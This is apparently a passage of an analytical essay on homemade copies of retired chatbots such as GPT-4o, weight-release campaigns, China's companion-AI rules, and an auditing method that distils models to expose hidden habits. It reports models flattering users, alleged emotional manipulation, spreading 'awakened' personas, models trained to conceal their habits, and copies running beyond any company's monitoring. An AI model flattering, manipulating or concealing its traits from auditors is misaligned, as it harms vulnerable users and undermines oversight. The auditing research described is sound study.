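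In the same example, though, each enthusiast receives 34 flattering replies a day, while the average user of the old chatbot received one. Retiring the model greatly reduces the total but can leave a small group with more of the behaviour than before. The replacement model affects the total far more than the copies do, because a new default that flattered in 5% of replies would still produce 50 million flattering replies a day.

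The "awakened" personas that spread among GPT-4o users in 2025 are the best example of apparent containment. People spread these personas by posting prompts that brought them out. The researchers who later copied one of the personas with 50 conversations argue that OpenAI stopped the spread in stages. It trained its models not to support such personas, then sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

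They think this worked because OpenAI controlled the weights and the computers running them, it was willing to train against the personas, and no other developer hosted the personas. They argue that it might have failed if any of these conditions had been missing. The prompts are still online, but pasting them into a different model generally doesn't reproduce the persona well.

This explanation fits the order of events, but there is no comparison case to test it against, and interest might have faded anyway. Retirement also came last, so it can't be the whole cause. The third condition is less secure than it sounds, because people can move the persona to a downloadable model without its developer's consent. Even if Google trains its next Gemma to resist such a persona, it can't change the copies of Gemma 4 that people already have.

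### What a company can't do once a copy exists

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering April 2025 update within days, and later routed some emotional conversations to a safety model. OpenAI can't do either for a copy on a home computer. If the copy encourages someone to stop taking medication, no company sees the conversation, and the owner would have to notice the fault and retrain the model. The owner may struggle to notice it, having built the copy because its replies felt right.

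The people who keep using copies are probably also those most attached to the original. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven more lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users emotionally in long conversations. The allegations concern the long, intimate use that a companion's owner wants to continue.

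A copy isn't necessarily more dangerous than GPT-4o was. One built on an instruct model keeps many of that model's refusals, and a newer student model may handle a crisis better than a model from 2024. A local copy also keeps private conversations away from companies, and no update can suddenly change it. But its safety depends on one person's choices, which nobody else can correct.

### The campaign to release the weights

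Some campaigners want OpenAI to give up control of the weights. On 7 October 2026 a long-time supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights. BlueBeba did not ask for training data, internal tools or training methods, and complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too outdated to offer but too valuable to release.

In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation had demanded the release of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify the weights, including commercially. It argued that release would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 system card, the model's safety report, had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy.

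Those ratings don't address the main objection, because none of the three categories covers flattery or emotional dependence. The card rated a fourth category, persuasion, as medium risk. The card also came out in August 2024, seven months before the version the coalition wants, and OpenAI changed the model's personality in between.

Damore's petition adds that other companies have released very large models, such as xAI's Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters. That shows releasing GPT-4o is technically possible, but few people could run it at home. By the petition's estimate, GPT-4o has 300 to 500 billion parameters, which would take up 150 to 250 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. That is about ten times the size of a compressed Gemma 4 31B, or more. Most users would need a company to host it, and that company would decide what monitoring to provide.

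Releasing GPT-4o's weights would let users keep the actual model instead of an imitation, and researchers could test copies against the original after the API versions close. But OpenAI could never reverse the release. Anyone could fine-tune the weights to remove refusals or increase the flattery. Student models built on them would also share GPT-4o's starting point, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share one.

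Fewer people have signed petitions to release GPT-4o's weights than to keep the model available. QbitAI counted 23,930 signatures in October on a petition to keep it in ChatGPT and the API, but only 472 on a February petition to release the weights for non-commercial research. Damore's separate petition had 1,234 in mid-February. OpenAI hasn't replied to the campaigners' latest requests.

The July coalition also proposed a fallback. If OpenAI hadn't decided whether to release the weights, it could promise not to delete them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights would let OpenAI decide about release later and give researchers supervised access without creating more unmonitored companions now, though it wouldn't give users their companion back.

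### China's rules and the removals of 15 July

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, regulate companion chatbots directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that imitate human personality and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They do not cover ordinary customer service and work assistants.

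The full text, in the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), forbids virtual partners and relatives for minors (Article 14) but doesn't ban companions for adults. Other articles require providers to step in when a user's life is in danger and to remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

Article 8 comes closest to a rule against sycophancy. In City-Yuwa's translation, it prohibits pandering to users to the point of inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. The Chinese wording, which Guo (郭, 2026) reproduces in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists the pandering, the dependence and the damage one after another. Under either wording, the clause probably does not cover flattery that harms no relationship.

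ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen app went further than the rules required, announcing on 3 July that they would remove user-made companions on the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed a similar feature on 30 June. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction (Song and Wen [宋 and 温], 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*).

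After the removals, Doubao directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app where they could still create such companions, as Lü (吕, 2026) reported in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*. Doubao also said it would keep the old conversations until 15 October so that users could take screenshots or export them. Moving the feature to a specialised app may make it easier to supervise, but anyone willing to install that app could keep using it.

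Some users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (Jiang 姜, 2026) describes a woman using the name Yezi who paid to export 35,000 messages from a platform that offered no bulk export. She condensed them into several thousand words of core memories and gave these to a role-playing app. The new companion no longer kept track of the time or reminded her to go to bed, and it seemed to have no life of its own, but she was still happy to have it back.

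Another user, Xiaojing, had talked for 673 days to a public companion that someone else had created. The platform didn't let her transfer those conversations, so she wrote out the companion's personality by hand and tried it in another app. The replies were incoherent and she gave up. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free export tool, and more than 200 people saved the instructions.

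Most of these attempts relied on memories and descriptions, not fine-tuning, so they are better evidence of how readily people try to move a companion than of how well its traits transfer. Unlike in GPT-4o's case, the platforms removed a feature and not the models behind it. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models for download, so a user of its app may be able to start from a model related to the one that played the companion, which nobody rebuilding GPT-4o can do at home.

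### Limiting copies through contracts and exports

OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A companion model built for private use may not compete with ChatGPT, and OpenAI would struggle to find one. The usual penalty, closing the user's account, also matters little to someone who kept the account for a model that has been retired.

Restricting chat exports would hinder copying more effectively, but it conflicts with people's rights to their own data. Article 16 of China's Measures requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records. This helps users obtain the material to recreate a companion, even though the Measures also discourage emotional dependence. The duties apply to those who provide a service to the public, so they appear not to cover a person who runs a copy only for themselves.

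Article 16 doesn't specify a file format or require a bulk export. A platform might argue that letting users select messages one at a time is enough, but that would make the right almost useless for a log of 35,000 messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. A companion's log is full of such data, but the right may not cover every reply the chatbot wrote.

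Obstructing exports would also hurt people who only want to keep a record, and determined users could still copy text from the screen. Damore collected complaints from February 2026 about download emails that never arrived, corrupt files and waits of over a week, and wondered whether this was "strain — or strategy". The rush before GPT-4o's retirement is enough to explain these problems, and nothing in the complaints shows that OpenAI interfered on purpose.

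### Protecting a person's persona

*CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) presents a technical defence that aims to stop someone from extracting a human's persona, rather than a chatbot's, from an archive of messages. In its main example, a company uses an employee's old emails and chats to write instructions that let an AI agent imitate that employee.

The employee can't change messages that the company already holds, but can add new ones. CounterPersona uses a language model to infer the employee's position on 16 traits, including politeness, assertiveness and preciseness, and reverses each one. It then identifies which reversed traits can appear naturally in the same sentence, and writes a few messages that express them. A persona extracted from the enlarged archive should be less accurate.

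This wouldn't help OpenAI protect GPT-4o. OpenAI would have had to insert out-of-character replies into its users' conversations, making the product worse for everyone. It also can't add anything to files users have already downloaded, and a user could drop the final weeks' replies before training.

CounterPersona draws attention to the user, whose persona is also in a companion's log. Lambent's student model trained on the user's messages as well as the chatbot's replies. Anyone who publishes a model trained this way may be publishing an imitation of themselves along with one of GPT-4o.

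### Finding and auditing a copy's teacher

If a company suspects that a public chatbot is an undisclosed copy, it can compare the chatbot's phrasing and syntax with those of the models it may have been copied from. A chatbot's claim to be ChatGPT is weak evidence of copying, since models also say this for other reasons. Even a reliable test needs access to the copy, so it can't be used on a model that one person runs at home. Hobbyists who publish their copies often name GPT-4o as the source, so no test is needed to identify it.

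The other half of Prasanna and colleagues' paper, "Distillation for Incrimination", starts with a known teacher that may have a hidden trait and trains a student in the hope that it will show the trait more readily. Because the teacher is already known, this is not a test of a copy's origin.

The researchers used 14 of the *AuditBench* models, versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden habits that their makers had trained them not to admit. For each of these "teachers", they trained a fresh Llama 3.3 70B, the "student", on the teacher's answers to ordinary chat requests and its probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They then asked teachers and students questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" The teachers described their hidden habits in 4%, 7% or 22% of answers, depending on the system prompt, and the corresponding averages for the students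 were 16%, 40% and 65%.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used each student's best result from any point in training, though they found that the advantage didn't depend on this choice. In a control that supports the main finding, students of an ordinary Llama teacher matched 12 of the 14 habits in at most 1.5% of answers to the most direct prompt. For the other two, emotional bonding and self-promotion, the rate was 16.5%. When pressed for a hidden goal, models tend to make one up about keeping users engaged, so an auditor investigating a companion chatbot should be wary of that answer.

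The method depends on the teacher and student being closely related. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, described the hidden habits in only 18% of answers, less often than the teachers did. Llama 3.1 70B, which shares the larger model's base, reached 63%. A copy of GPT-4o built on Gemma therefore can't be relied on to reveal GPT-4o's hidden habits. People building copies at home also lack the token probabilities.

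OpenAI is in a much better position because, before retiring a model or using it as a teacher, it could train one of the model's own earlier checkpoints on the model's answers and question the resulting student. If the student admitted to a specific behaviour, investigators could check the original model for it. A lack of admissions would prove little, since students rarely admitted anything when their teachers had learned concealment by a different training method. A student that can describe a habit of flattery also doesn't necessarily flatter, so the company would still have to test how the model's successor treats users.
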